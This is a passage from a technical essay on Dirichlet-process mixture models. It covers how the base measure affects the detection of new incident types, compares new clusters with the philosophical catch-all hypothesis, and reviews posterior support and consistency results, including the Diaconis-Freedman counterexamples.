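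G₀ determines which values of φ are possible and how plausible each one is. Nguyen shows that the support of a Dirichlet process contains only distributions that stay within the range G₀ covers. If G₀ stops at 60 days, a hundred reports of patients who needed a year of extra care will not produce a cluster with a typical harm of a year. The model will place them in clusters with a typical harm of 60 days or less and treat them as extreme cases. A normal G₀ avoids this problem because it covers every value, but it still makes some values more plausible than others. Antoniak describes the shape of the base measure as the statistician's prior guess at the distribution, and α as the number of observations that guess is worth.

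Rao describes a genetic application in which the data are stretches of chromosome, recorded as strings of zeros and ones at a fixed number of sites. Each cluster has a prototype string, which G₀ generates by an independent random choice at every site, and the kernel copies the prototype with a small chance of error at each site. With 20 sites there are more than a million possible prototypes, and the model can infer one that no geneticist has seen, but it cannot infer that a chromosome has an extra site or that some site has a third variant.

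### Why a vague base measure hides new types

A monitor who knows little about future types might make G₀ very wide so as to exclude nothing. In the example, raising the standard deviation of G₀ from 10 to 1,000 cuts the probability that the sixteen-day report belongs to a new type from 14.6 to 0.18 per cent. That is less than a tenth of the probability reserved for a new type before the report was read, even though the harm is three standard deviations from the only known type.

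The table gives the result for several widths. The last column is the harm, above the typical two days, at which a new cluster becomes as likely as the known one.

| Standard deviation of G₀ | Reserve | Probability that a sixteen-day report is new | Harm at which new and known are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 11.8% | 35 days |
| 2.8 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 21 days |
| 10 | 2.0% | 14.6% | 23 days |
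| 100 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 35 days |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.18% | 50 days |

The reserve stays the same size, but a wider G₀ puts more of it on harms that no hospital will ever record. With a standard deviation of 1,000, G₀ gives only 0.8 per cent of its probability to types whose typical harm is between three minutes and five and a half years. The rest goes to shorter or longer times, many of which would have hundreds of digits if written in days. Such a wide G₀ amounts to a confident but absurd forecast about new types. A very narrow G₀ also fails. As its standard deviation approaches zero, every new type resembles a fall, so the harm figure gives no information about whether a type is new, and the probability returns to 2.0 per cent.

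The same thing happens in hypothesis testing. A conventional test would reject the hypothesis that the sixteen-day report is a fall, because a fall would produce a figure at least that far from the centre in only 0.27 per cent of cases. A Bayesian comparison takes the ratio of the report's density under φ = 0 to its density under a value drawn from G₀. The ratio is 8.6 to 1 in favour of a new value when G₀ has a standard deviation of 10, and 11 to 1 against it when the standard deviation is 1,000. As G₀ widens further, the ratio against a new value grows without limit, however extreme the observation. This is the Bartlett-Lindley effect, which Maurice Bartlett and Dennis Lindley discussed in 1957. It follows from the sensitivity of the marginal likelihood that Gelman and Yao warn about, because the average over G₀ is the marginal likelihood of a cluster with one report in it.

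A mixture model makes this comparison for every report in the file. *Low Information Omnibus (LIO) Priors for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Shi, Martens and colleagues, 2019) cites a textbook by Gelman and co-authors for the point that a vague G₀ places "a heavy penalty on the introduction of new clusters". Shi and colleagues add that a widely dispersed G₀ is in effect highly informative, since it implies that all the data belong together.

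For any fixed width the penalty is finite, and it applies only once per cluster because the members share a single φ. Suppose several reports of sixteen days arrive, the average for falls stays fixed, and the reports are either all falls or all of one new type. With a standard deviation of 10, four such reports make the new type more likely than not. With a standard deviation of 1,000, it takes six. A statistician describing a large dataset may tolerate waiting for two more incidents, but the delay is a drawback of the wider setting, cautious as it looked, in a monitor meant to detect dangerous new types early.

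The computation can add to the delay. Neal examines a shortcut that estimates the average over G₀ from a few random draws of φ. If none of the draws is near the observation, the simulation opens new clusters less often than the exact rule would, and it tends to discard those it does open at the next pass. When G₀ has a standard deviation of 10, about 23 per cent of draws fall within three units of the sixteen-day report, compared with 0.24 per cent when it is 1,000. Neal's own algorithms avoid this error. Separately, Rao notes that simulations that move one report at a time rarely split a large cluster in two, because moving the first few reports creates improbable groupings. Spills grouped with equipment failures may stay there even when a separate cluster would be just as probable, unless the software can also split and merge whole clusters.

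### Choosing the width

Shi and colleagues propose setting the width of G₀ from rough knowledge of the data. The investigator guesses the median and the value that 95 per cent of cases fall below, and the method uses these guesses to put the data on a common scale. It then chooses G₀ so that 99 per cent of components have their centres within ten standard deviations of the middle, which gives the centres a standard deviation of about 3.9. With a normal G₀ of that width, the sixteen-day report has a 25 per cent chance of being new, close to the highest that any width can give. Shi and colleagues designed the method to estimate the distribution of data like those at hand, and they want new components to lie near existing data points. A monitor concerned about harms far outside past experience has a reason to want some new components farther away.

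Another approach changes α along with G₀. Bush, Lee and MacEachern (2010), in *Minimally informative prior distributions for non‐parametric Bayesian analysis*, based their method on "local mass", which is roughly α multiplied by the probability G₀ gives to the neighbourhood of the data. If G₀ becomes a hundred times wider, α can become a hundred times larger, and the weight of a new cluster near the data hardly changes. Lee, MacEachern and colleagues (2014), in *Local-Mass Preserving Prior Distributions for Nonparametric Bayesian Models*, extended the idea to the Pitman-Yor process. When the analyst chose the spread of G₀ arbitrarily, their priors gave more stable clusterings than the traditional ones, and Lee and colleagues recommended them as a replacement.

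This repair works less well when the reserve is used as a forecast. In the example, a standard deviation of 1,000 with α = 100 gives the sixteen-day report a 15.3 per cent chance of being new, almost the same as before. But the reserve is now 100/150, or 67 per cent, so the model predicts that two out of three future reports will be of a new type, almost all with impossible amounts of harm. The clusters near the data can be sensible even when the reserve is useless as a forecast, so a published reserve means little without its G₀.

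Since no width is neutral, the monitor should at least repeat the analysis with several widths. Grün, Malsiner-Walli and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2021) do this for ordinary mixtures with an uncertain number of components, using the Galaxy data, a standard test set for clustering methods. They were responding to Murray Aitkin, who had objected that the prior assumptions in Bayesian analyses of these data were obscure but strongly affected the results.

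### Learning what new types look like

The monitor can put priors on the centre and width of G₀ instead of fixing them. Neal notes that the kernel and the base measure may depend on further parameters with their own priors, and Rao describes such priors as typical practice. The idea goes back to Antoniak, whose mixtures of Dirichlet processes are, roughly, Dirichlet processes with a random base measure. When G₀ has unknown parameters, each known cluster provides evidence about them, so the model's forecast for the next new cluster depends on what earlier ones were like.

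Suppose the hospital's five types have known typical harms of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days. On the doubling scale, their average is four days and their standard deviation is 1.6 doublings. Fitting a normal G₀ to these values and ignoring any error in the fit gives a chance of about 1 in 4 million that a sixth type has a typical harm of 1,000 days or more. The hierarchical version treats the centre and width of G₀ as uncertain. With the usual flat priors on the centre and the logarithm of the width, the forecast for the sixth type is a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the chance rises to 0.5 per cent.

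These numbers differ so much because the monitor has only five types to learn from, even though the file holds 100 reports. Sixty falls give a very precise estimate of the typical harm of a fall, but only one example of what a type can be like. The 0.5 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that typical harms follow a bell curve on the doubling scale, which five values can hardly test.

A group can also use what has been learned from other groups. In a hierarchical Dirichlet process, each ward has its own mixture, and the wards share a base measure that is itself drawn from another Dirichlet process. Because this draw is discrete, different wards can have exactly the same φ. A report that opens a new cluster in the maternity ward may belong to a type the surgical ward already has, and the maternity ward then starts with the surgical ward's estimate of that type's harm. If the type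 is new to the whole hospital, its φ comes from the top-level base measure, which the monitor has to specify in the usual way.

Learning the base measure doesn't change the recorded variables or the kernel that the monitor chose at the start. It also relies on the next type coming from the same population as the earlier ones, so five familiar kinds of hospital accident inform the forecast for a sixth even if the sixth has nothing in common with them.

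Another assumption is that a cluster's size carries no information about its φ. This follows from the formula for the joint probability of the clusters and their parameters, which Rao writes out as a product of a part for the grouping, controlled by α, and a part for the φ's, controlled by G₀. In the hospital example, the model therefore treats rare types of accident as exactly as harmful, on average, as common ones. If rare accidents tend to be worse, perhaps because staff have no routine for them, the model will underestimate the harm of new types, most of which are rare. Learning G₀ from past clusters does not correct this, because the fire and the falls each count as one type. The monitor would need a prior that links frequency to harm.

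## A new cluster compared with a catch-all hypothesis

A Dirichlet-process mixture reserves probability for types of incident that nobody has seen, as long as they fit the kernel and the base measure. For theories that nobody has thought of, philosophers of science use the catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses is true. Since both set probability aside for something unknown, a monitor could easily mistake the mixture's reserved probability for the probability that current theories are wrong.

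### The catch-all hypothesis

The philosopher Abner Shimony used the catch-all hypothesis in 1970 to represent open-mindedness in Bayesian reasoning. As Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) report in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, he suggested giving numerical priors to the other hypotheses but not to the catch-all. In 1992 John Earman described it as a reserve of probability for theories not yet formulated. When scientists formulate a new theory, they "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability for it, and the older theories keep theirs.

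Earman was dissatisfied with this picture, partly because each new theory leaves less probability for the next. If the catch-all starts with 10 per cent and every new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory starts with about 0.01 per cent. He also doubted that shaving off could describe scientific revolutions, which involve radically new theories.

Wenmackers and Romeijn treat a hypothesis as a set of probability functions over the possible observations. "The coin is fair", for example, is the single function that gives every sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. They define the catch-all as the set of all probability functions over the same observations that no current theory produces. It has no further content, so nobody can calculate how probable it makes the evidence. Its prior is positive but has no definite value. As a result, the absolute probabilities of the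 explicit hypotheses are also indefinite, and only the ratios between them have definite values.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford's 2006 book on "unconceived alternatives" gives a reason to take the catch-all seriously. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, summarise his argument as an induction from history. Earlier scientists failed to think of all the plausible theories of the phenomena they studied, so today's scientists have very probably failed too. According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, this undermines eliminative inference, in which scientists rule out all but one of the plausible explanations and accept the one that remains. If they probably missed a plausible explanation, the remaining one does not deserve a high probability.

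Stanford's conclusion is controversial, and Buonocore and colleagues mention the objection that his induction is less new than it looks. The kind of alternative he had in mind matters more here. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) quotes a passage in which he expects future scientists to regard some of today's unconceived theories as "absolutely fundamental".

### Why the two look alike

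The argument for treating a new cluster as an unconceived hypothesis has four premises:

- Before report 101 arrives, nobody has described the type of incident it will turn out to be, if that type is new.
- The prior nevertheless gives a positive probability to the report's being of an undescribed type.
- If the report opens a new cluster, the model attaches a definite component to it, with its own typical harm.
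- An unconceived hypothesis that scientists shave off from the catch-all has the same history: undescribed at first, it had a positive probability all along and acquired definite content when the evidence called for it.

On this argument, a new cluster is a newly conceived hypothesis, and the reserve is the prior probability of the catch-all.

The second and third premises are true of any Dirichlet-process mixture. The first is ambiguous because nobody has named the new type, but the kernel and the base measure already describe every type it could be. Stanford's unconceived alternatives have no such description. According to the fourth premise, two histories are similar, and a worked example shows how similar they are.

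### Five positive tests

Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each with a strip that detects a harmful strain of Salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The likelihood of this result is one in ten billion for a clean kitchen and 0.032 per cent for an unclean one. If she gave the two hypotheses equal priors, an unclean kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as a clean one.

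Five positives are very improbable even for an unclean kitchen, so she considers a third hypothesis. The strips may be contaminated, in which case every test is positive whatever the state of the dish, and the likelihood is 1. She separates this hypothesis from the catch-all, gives it a prior retroactively and recalculates. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen. Standard Bayesian updating does not allow her to add a hypothesis this way, because it was not in the prior and she has already used the evidence.

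Wenmackers and Romeijn do not discuss mixture models, so the following calculation adds one to their example. Suppose the inspector has visited 100 other kitchens, 50 of each type, and knows the two infection rates exactly. She uses a Dirichlet-process mixture with α = 1 and a uniform G₀, so a new type's infection rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Before the tests, the probability reserved for a new type is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

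After five positives, the clean type has a weight of 50 × 0.01⁵, which is negligible, and the unclean type has 50 × 0.2⁵, or 0.016. A new type has α times the average of p⁵ over all infection rates p, which is 1/6, or 0.167. The probability that this kitchen is of a new type is therefore 0.167/(0.167 + 0.016), or 91 per cent. If it is, its expected infection rate is 6/7, or 86 per cent.

The table compares the forecasts for a sixth dish. In the second row, the three hypotheses have equal priors, and a kitchen tested with contaminated strips is as likely to be clean as unclean.

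| Model | Sixth test is positive | Sixth dish is infected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or unclean kitchen | 20% | 20% |
| Clean kitchen, unclean kitchen or contaminated strips | 99.97% | 10.5% |
| Dirichlet-process mixture | 80% | 80% |

If the strips are contaminated, the mixture predicts the next test far better than the inspector's original two hypotheses do, but it predicts infection far worse. The new cluster correctly indicates that something unusual has happened, but represents it as exceptionally dangerous food. More results from the same strips increase the error. After ten positives out of ten, the probability of a new type is above 99.99 per cent and its expected infection rate is 92 per cent. If the first kitchen opened a new cluster with five positives and the next kitchen tested with these strips also gives five, the second joins that cluster with a probability of about 75 per cent,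 so the faulty strips begin to look like an outbreak.

The mixture did have a component for the pattern of results. Wenmackers and Romeijn formalise the contaminated strips as a constant positive rate of 100 per cent, and the uniform G₀ includes rates arbitrarily close to that. The inspector's new idea was about what the results meant. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe in a footnote how the evidence changes from five infected dishes to five dishes that appear infected. The mixture represents a positive test and an infected dish with the same variable, so it cannot distinguish them. The inspector could tell them apart by testing a strip on sterile water, but the mixture gives no reason to run this test, because sterile water does not come from any type of kitchen.

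### Clusters coexist and rival hypotheses do not

In the mixture, clean kitchens, unclean kitchens and kitchens of the new type all exist at once. Before the visit, the unclean type has a predictive probability of 50/101, or 49.5 per cent, which is a forecast that about half of future kitchens will be unclean. The same probability for a scientific theory would mean serious doubt about whether it is true. Discovering a new type lowers the predictive probabilities of the known types by about 1 per cent of their value. By contrast, when the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, the probability of her leading hypothesis drops from near certainty to 0.03 per cent.

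A defender of the analogy can reply that the hypotheses concern this one kitchen, which is of the clean type, the unclean type or a type not seen before. These possibilities do exclude one another, so the last is a catch-all relative to the types seen so far. This is a good reply when the task is to diagnose a single case, and it explains why a high probability of a new cluster is a sensible reason to investigate.

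The comparison is less convincing for theories that cover many cases. If the strips came from a box that the inspector opened months ago, some of her earlier results are doubtful too, and she may have to reclassify kitchens that she closed. The new cluster doesn't change the meaning of the 100 earlier results. Likewise, the understaffing theory would change how the hospital interprets its old reports, but a sixth cluster would not.

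In Earman's account, each new theory takes probability from the catch-all and leaves less for later theories, but discoveries do not use up the Dirichlet or Pitman-Yor reserve. Under both processes, new types keep appearing forever, whereas someone who gives the catch-all a probability of 30 per cent gives 70 per cent to the possibility that the true theory is already on the list and no other will ever be needed.

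### The catch-all has no likelihood

Unlike a catch-all hypothesis, a new cluster assigns a definite probability to the data before anyone knows what the cluster is. In the inspector's mixture, the probability of five positives under a new cluster is 1/6, the average over G₀, and the figure of 91 per cent depends on that number.

Suppose the inspector gives the catch-all a prior of 1 per cent, against Shimony's advice, and divides the rest equally between the clean and unclean kitchens. After five positives, the catch-all's posterior could be anywhere from zero, if the unknown theories make that result impossible, to 98 per cent, if they make it certain. The tests do not show where in this range it lies, because that depends on what the unknown theories predict.

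The mixture gives a definite figure only because G₀ is specified. Suppose the inspector replaces the uniform G₀ with one that favours low infection rates, with a density proportional to (1 − p)⁸ and an average of 10 per cent. This is reasonable because the 100 earlier kitchens had an average rate of 10.5 per cent. The probability that the new type produces five positives is now 1 in 2,002, and the probability that the kitchen is of a new type falls from 91 to 3 per cent. The figure therefore depends on the new types the inspector expected, and it is useful to the extent that she had reasons for G₀.

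Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the opposite drawback. In their framework a person can say how much better one available hypothesis is than another, but her probabilities are conditional on one of the available hypotheses being true. They admit that this provides less guidance than standard Bayesianism. An inspector who must decide tonight whether to close a restaurant needs to know how probable an infection is, and she can't get that from a ratio between two hypotheses if both may be false.

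### A model gives no probability to its own falsity

The probabilities of all known types and of a new type add up to one. They cover every outcome the mixture allows, including infinitely many unseen types, so no probability is left for the possibility that the mixture is the wrong model. The hospital's reserve of 0.99 per cent is therefore the probability of a new type, assuming that the groupings are exchangeable and that the kernel, G₀ and α are right.

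A monitor who trusts the model less can include it in a larger set of hypotheses. Suppose the monitor gives the mixture 90 per cent probability and the catch-all 10 per cent. The mixture then contributes 0.9 per cent to the probability that report 101 is of a new type. The catch-all contributes between 0 and 10 per cent, so the total lies between 0.9 and 10.9 per cent.

Wenmackers and Romeijn similarly point out that the food inspector's catch-all is larger than the set of all constant infection rates, because she may later have to question even the assumptions that the rate is constant and that the dishes are independent. Suppose she tests ten dishes, and the first five are negative and the last five positive. Most people would suspect that something changed halfway through. The mixture with a uniform G₀ ignores the order of the results. It gives a new type a probability of just 6 per cent,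 and its most probable explanation is an ordinary unclean kitchen.

Another hypothesis is that the kitchen is clean and the strips became contaminated after the fifth test. It gives the observed sequence a likelihood of 0.95, about 9,000 times that of an unclean kitchen. No value of φ corresponds to this hypothesis, so no new cluster can represent it, however large α is.

A flexible model can also make it harder to notice that something is wrong with it. The inspector doubted her strips because five positives were improbable under both of her hypotheses. If she expected clean and unclean kitchens equally often, the chance of that result was 1 in 6,250. The mixture raises that chance to about 1 in 550, because a new type could easily have produced the result. The result is still surprising, and the new cluster draws attention to it, but an inspector who accepts the cluster as an explanation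 has less reason to examine the strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn's model does not provide a warning either, since they treat the decision to look for a new theory as external to it.

### Beliefs about novelty without names

The reserved probability is best defended as a belief about groupings that people can hold without naming any type, rather than as the probability of the catch-all hypothesis.

Schipper takes these unlabelled beliefs seriously as probabilities because they affect how people act. People can bet on a new type appearing without saying what it would be. Under De Morgan's rule, after 100 reports, someone who cares only about expected winnings would value a bet that pays 101 euros if the next report is of a new type at one euro. Choices between bets also reveal the parameters. Suppose the second and third reports are of one type and the first is of another. If the same person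 values a bet that pays one euro if the fourth report is of a new type at 50 cents, and a bet that pays one euro if it matches the first at 12.5 cents, their beliefs must have α = 1 and d = 0.5.

Schipper also shows that De Morgan's rule, the Dirichlet rule and the Pitman-Yor rule all satisfy reverse Bayesianism, the principle that the odds between things a person already knew about should not change when the person learns of something new. In the hospital with α = 1, the odds that report 101 is a fall rather than a fire are 60 to 1 under the Dirichlet process and 119 to 1 under Pitman-Yor with d = 0.5. If report 101 turns out to be a chemical spill, both odds stay the same for report 102. The rule that Wenmackers and Romeijn use for new hypotheses also preserves odds, so the analogy between clusters and hypotheses is strongest here.

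Exchangeability of groupings does not guarantee reverse Bayesianism. If the monitor thinks after 100 reports that d is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, with α = 1, the odds of a fall against a fire are about 80 to 1. A chemical spill then raises the odds to about 98 to 1, because it is evidence for the larger discount. This is ordinary learning about d, so a monitor who follows the earlier advice to put a prior on d has to give up reverse Bayesianism.

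There are more serious reasons to give it up. Schipper notes that violations are reasonable when a discovery overturns a person's interpretation of what they already knew, and argues that this does not happen when someone only samples objects. But it does happen to the food inspector. Her odds between the two original hypotheses, which both assume that the strips work, stay above three million to one. Her odds that the kitchen is unclean fall from three million to one to almost exactly even, because positive results from contaminated strips are no evidence about the food.

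Unlabelled beliefs contain no information about harm or about whether two unseen types share a cause. They also depend on someone being able to tell whether two reports are of the same type. The hospital's staff make that judgment with the categories they already have, so if those categories are mistaken, they may file a new type under an old name.

The economist Ulrich Witt similarly argued in 2009 that models of this kind deal only with novelty of the lowest degree, since the meaning of every outcome is known beforehand. Schipper replies that the model never lists the outcomes, but agrees that it does not describe what they mean, and calls it "a theory of the occurrences of novelty". The reply is fair, but someone who wants to predict harm mainly needs to know what the outcome means.

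As a theory of occurrences, a Bayesian nonparametric prior can still support Stanford's argument. If four successive generations of scientists in a field each adopted a fundamental theory that none of their predecessors had held, we can treat each generation as a draw from the urn and each theory as a type. With α = 1, the probability that the next generation will also adopt a new theory is 20 per cent under the Dirichlet process and 60 per cent under Pitman-Yor with d = 0.5. This calculation assumes that the generations are exchangeable, and four draws are too few to settle the value of d. It still gives a rough probability that the current theory will be replaced, without requiring a description of the replacement. Without that description, however, it cannot predict the result of a single experiment.

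### When open-mindedness prevents learning

The catch-all allows hypotheses of any form to enter the analysis, but this can keep a person from ever learning the truth. Under standard Bayesian updating, someone whose prior includes the true hypothesis is practically certain to make predictions that approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that this guarantee still holds when new hypotheses can arrive along the way, provided that only finitely many ever do. If they never stop arriving, every version of the procedure that Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed can fail, even after the true hypothesis has been added.

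The counterexample uses a fair coin, and the person already considers the hypothesis that it is fair. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis that gives the observed sequence a probability of 1 and then makes a biased prediction for toss 21. The fair-coin hypothesis gave that sequence a probability of about one in a million. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior only a thousandth as large, it is now about a thousand times as probable and determines the next prediction. Later tosses reduce its advantage, but by then someone has proposed another hypothesis that fits the longer record perfectly.

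Shaving off does not prevent this. Each new theory can have half the prior of the one before, as in Earman's well, and still dominate if enough tosses have passed since the last arrival. In the simplest case, each wait needs to be only one toss longer than the previous one. Earman feared that late theories would start with too little probability to compete, but Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the greater danger is that false theories keep gaining too much.

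Nobody would deliberately add tailor-made hypotheses forever, and Sterkenburg and de Heide concede that real scientists look for new hypotheses mainly when the existing ones fit badly. But scientists do not know when they have found the truth, so they cannot use that to decide when to stop adding hypotheses. Ordinary research also produces many hypotheses that fit past data well because someone designed them to fit it.

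The repair is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the person did. Its probability when it is added equals its prior, which must come from a fixed total that all later hypotheses share. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, predictions of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities. They conjecture that the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

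The drawback is that evidence gathered before a hypothesis was proposed no longer supports it. With equal priors for the three hypotheses, the inspector who thinks of contaminated strips after five positives can give them a probability of only one third, and nearly all the remaining probability stays with the unclean kitchen. A sixth positive raises the probability of contaminated strips to 71 per cent, and a seventh to 93 per cent. In the original story she orders no more dishes, because she already finds the five results convincing.

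The intuition behind the original story is sound in her case, because contaminated strips are a simple possibility that she could have described before the visit, and it would have predicted five positives. A hypothesis fitted to 20 coin tosses afterwards doesn't deserve the same credit. The repair treats both kinds of hypothesis alike, which is a reasonable precaution when nobody can reliably tell them apart.

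A Dirichlet-process mixture avoids the problem in another way. A new cluster does get credit for the data that prompted it, but only as much as the probability of those data averaged over G₀. For the five positives this average is 1/6, although the best-fitting infection rate would give them a probability of 1. The inspector fixed G₀ before the tests, so nobody can add a component afterwards to match the results. This protection depends on having the full list of possible components in advance, and that list did not include contaminated strips.

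## Whether a prior over all distributions covers all explanations

The food inspector's mixture could not represent contaminated strips partly because it allowed only constant infection rates. A defender of nonparametric priors can reply that a statistician need not use such a limited set of hypotheses. A Dirichlet process can spread its probability over all distributions on the recorded data. If a hypothesis is just a set of probability functions over the observations, as Wenmackers and Romeijn define it, such a prior seems to leave nothing out. Hjort (2003) similarly argues in *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* that models with a fixed number of parameters can never be fully correct, whereas a nonparametric prior may include most of the ways the data could conceivably have arisen.

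### What the support contains

The support of a prior is the set of distributions for which every surrounding neighbourhood has positive prior probability, so its extent depends on what counts as a neighbourhood. In the weak topology, the usual choice, we define a neighbourhood of a distribution Q by picking finitely many ranges of harm and a tolerance for each. No range may have an endpoint to which Q gives positive probability. The neighbourhood contains every distribution that gives each range the same probability as Q, to within the tolerance. Nguyen showed that the support of a Dirichlet process contains only distributions that stay within the range of G₀, and Hjort (2000), in *Bayesian analysis for a generalised Dirichlet process prior*, proves that the weak support contains all such distributions. With a normal G₀, the weak support therefore contains every distribution on the real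 line.

Suppose the hospital's monitor divides harm into four ranges, G₀ gives each of them 25 per cent, and α is 1. The true shares are 60, 25, 12 and 3 per cent. The probability that a distribution drawn from this prior has all four shares within one percentage point of the truth is about nine in a million. Because that probability is positive, enough reports will outweigh it. If the prior allowed only bell curves, the probability could be exactly zero, because there may be no mean and variance that bring all four shares that close to the truth.

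Al-Labadi (2018) states the result more strongly in *The Two-Sample Problem Via Relative Belief Ratio*, writing that with a normal base measure the process "can choose any probability measure". This is too loose, because a draw from a Dirichlet process is always discrete. A draw can come within any given tolerance of a bell curve but can never be one. Al-Labadi adds that real data are discrete anyway because instruments have finite accuracy. That is a fair reply when harm is counted in days.

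A stricter definition of a neighbourhood gives a smaller support. Hjort shows that if the ranges can be any sets, the support contains only distributions that give zero probability wherever G₀ does. Suppose every wrong-patient case led to exactly ten extra days. A normal G₀ gives zero probability to exactly ten days, so the distribution of extra days belongs to the weak support but not to the smaller one.

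### Why every single distribution has probability zero

A prior with large support can still give every particular distribution probability zero. In the earlier example with parameters 0.8 and 0.2, the prior for the share of incidents that used up more than a week is continuous, so the probability that the share is exactly 15 per cent is zero. Every distribution with that share therefore has prior probability zero, and the same argument works for any other share. The only exception is a G₀ that puts all its probability on one point.

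In the four-range example, the probability also approaches zero as the tolerance shrinks. Cutting the tolerance from one percentage point to a tenth of a point reduces the probability from nine in a million to about nine in a billion.

This is often harmless for forecasting, because distributions close to the truth give nearly the same forecasts. But if the hypotheses are single distributions, the prior fails the open-mindedness condition described at the start. This also matters for any bound on harm that requires the true hypothesis to have positive prior probability.

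### When the posterior finds the truth

A posterior is consistent at a true distribution if the probability it assigns to every neighbourhood of that distribution tends to one as independent observations from the distribution accumulate. This is easy to see for the Dirichlet process, because its forecast combines G₀ with the observed frequencies, and the weight on G₀, α/(α + n), shrinks to zero as the number of observations n grows. Ghosh (1998), in *Bayesian Density Estimation*, states that the process is consistent in the weak topology whatever the true distribution.

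Mixtures need a different argument, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence of an alternative density g from the true density f₀ is the average of log(f₀/g) over observations drawn from f₀, so it measures how quickly evidence for f₀ over g accumulates. If the true share of falls is 60 per cent, the divergence of the 50 per cent hypothesis is 0.020 per report. Over 100 reports with 60 falls, the likelihood ratio is e to the power 2.0, or 7.5, which is the ratio between the likelihoods of 8.1 and 1.1 per cent in the first example.

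A true density is in the Kullback-Leibler support of a prior if, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the densities whose divergence from the truth is less than ε. This is a stronger requirement than weak support, because a discrete distribution can be arbitrarily close to a bell curve in the weak topology and still have infinite divergence from it. A plain Dirichlet process therefore has no continuous density in its Kullback-Leibler support, but adding a kernel removes this obstacle.

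Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that Kullback-Leibler support is enough for weak consistency when the observations are independent draws from the true density. Her original theorem, which Ghosh reproduces, also requires statistical tests that separate the truth from everything outside a neighbourhood of it, with error rates that tend to zero. Such tests always exist for weak neighbourhoods. The data then reduce the combined weight of the distributions outside the neighbourhood at some exponential rate. Distributions with a very small divergence from the truth lose weight more slowly, so they eventually dominate, however small their prior probability was.

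Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi (1999), in *Posterior consistency of Dirichlet mixtures in density estimation*, settled the question for Dirichlet mixtures of bell curves, the most popular case. Ghosh describes some of the sufficient conditions. A smooth density with a single peak, a bounded range and finite entropy is in the Kullback-Leibler support. If the range is unbounded, the tails of the true density and of G₀ must be compatible. Wu and Ghosal (2008), in *Kullback Leibler property of kernel mixture priors in Bayesian density estimation*, extended the results to many other kernels, including the gamma and Weibull, without requiring the true density to be a mixture of the chosen kernel. They also showed that the property still holds when the parameters of G₀ have a prior, provided it holds for a set of parameter values with positive probability.

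These results support the defender's case, but they hold only if the kernel can become narrow. The monitor's kernel had a fixed variance of 1 on the doubling scale. Mixtures of it can be wide or lopsided, or have several peaks, but they cannot reproduce a peak narrower than the kernel, so they would always be too spread out for a type of incident that causes between nine and eleven lost days every time. The monitor can avoid this by putting a prior on the kernel's width.

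Weak consistency concerns the probabilities of ranges, not the exact shape of the density curve. *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) shows that the whole curve converges if the prior also puts little probability near very rough densities. Hjort thinks weak consistency is enough for most statistical and decision problems, which seems right for a monitor who mainly wants the probability of a long stay.

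### The Diaconis-Freedman counterexamples

Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that a Bayesian's posterior is consistent for all true distributions except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. This is only partly reassuring, because the prior itself determines which exceptions to ignore. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a prior that Freedman constructed in 1963 for data that are positive whole numbers. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, and it is in the prior's weak support, meaning that every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. But the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, so a Bayesian with this prior becomes certain of a distribution whose mean is a third of the true mean. Weak support is therefore not enough for consistency.

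Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior. Diaconis and Freedman then found failures in priors that practising Bayesians had suggested. Suppose each measurement equals an unknown quantity θ plus a random error. We give θ a normal prior and draw the error distribution from a Dirichlet process, made symmetric around zero, with a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution as G₀. For some smooth, symmetric error distributions with three peaks, the estimate of θ never settles. In large samples, it is too high by about some fixed amount γ roughly half the time and too low by about γ the other half. The ordinary mean or median would converge to the true value.

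The failure happens because, for these error distributions, the flexible prior affects the estimate almost as if the errors had come from G₀. In a simplified version, each measurement is equally likely to be about 5 units above or 5 units below θ. A Cauchy model of the errors fits these data best when θ is near one of the two groups, about 4.9 units from its true value, and the other group is treated as outliers. After 20 evenly divided measurements, each wrong value is about 200 million times as likely as the true one. One more measurement on the upper side makes the upper value about a hundred times as probable as the lower, so chance imbalances determine which wrong value is more probable.

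One could object that the prior excluded the truth, because the true error distribution is continuous and the Dirichlet process produces only discrete ones. Diaconis and Freedman reply that the truth does lie in the weak support. They add that the process gives zero probability to every particular distribution, so after any failure one can find a feature that separates the troublesome distribution from a set with full prior probability. In a discussion printed with their paper, Andrew Barron argued that the Dirichlet process was a poor choice of prior. Ghosh supports a version of this reply. Adding θ destroys the property that makes the Dirichlet process consistent by itself, but a prior with Kullback-Leibler support keeps that support when θ is added, so Schwartz's theorem applies.

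If a prior gives a favoured hypothesis zero probability, a monitor might add a lump of positive probability on it. By Doob's theorem, the posterior will then concentrate on that hypothesis if it is true. But Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that adding a single lump to a consistent prior can make it inconsistent, so the posterior may fail to converge to the truth when a different hypothesis is true.

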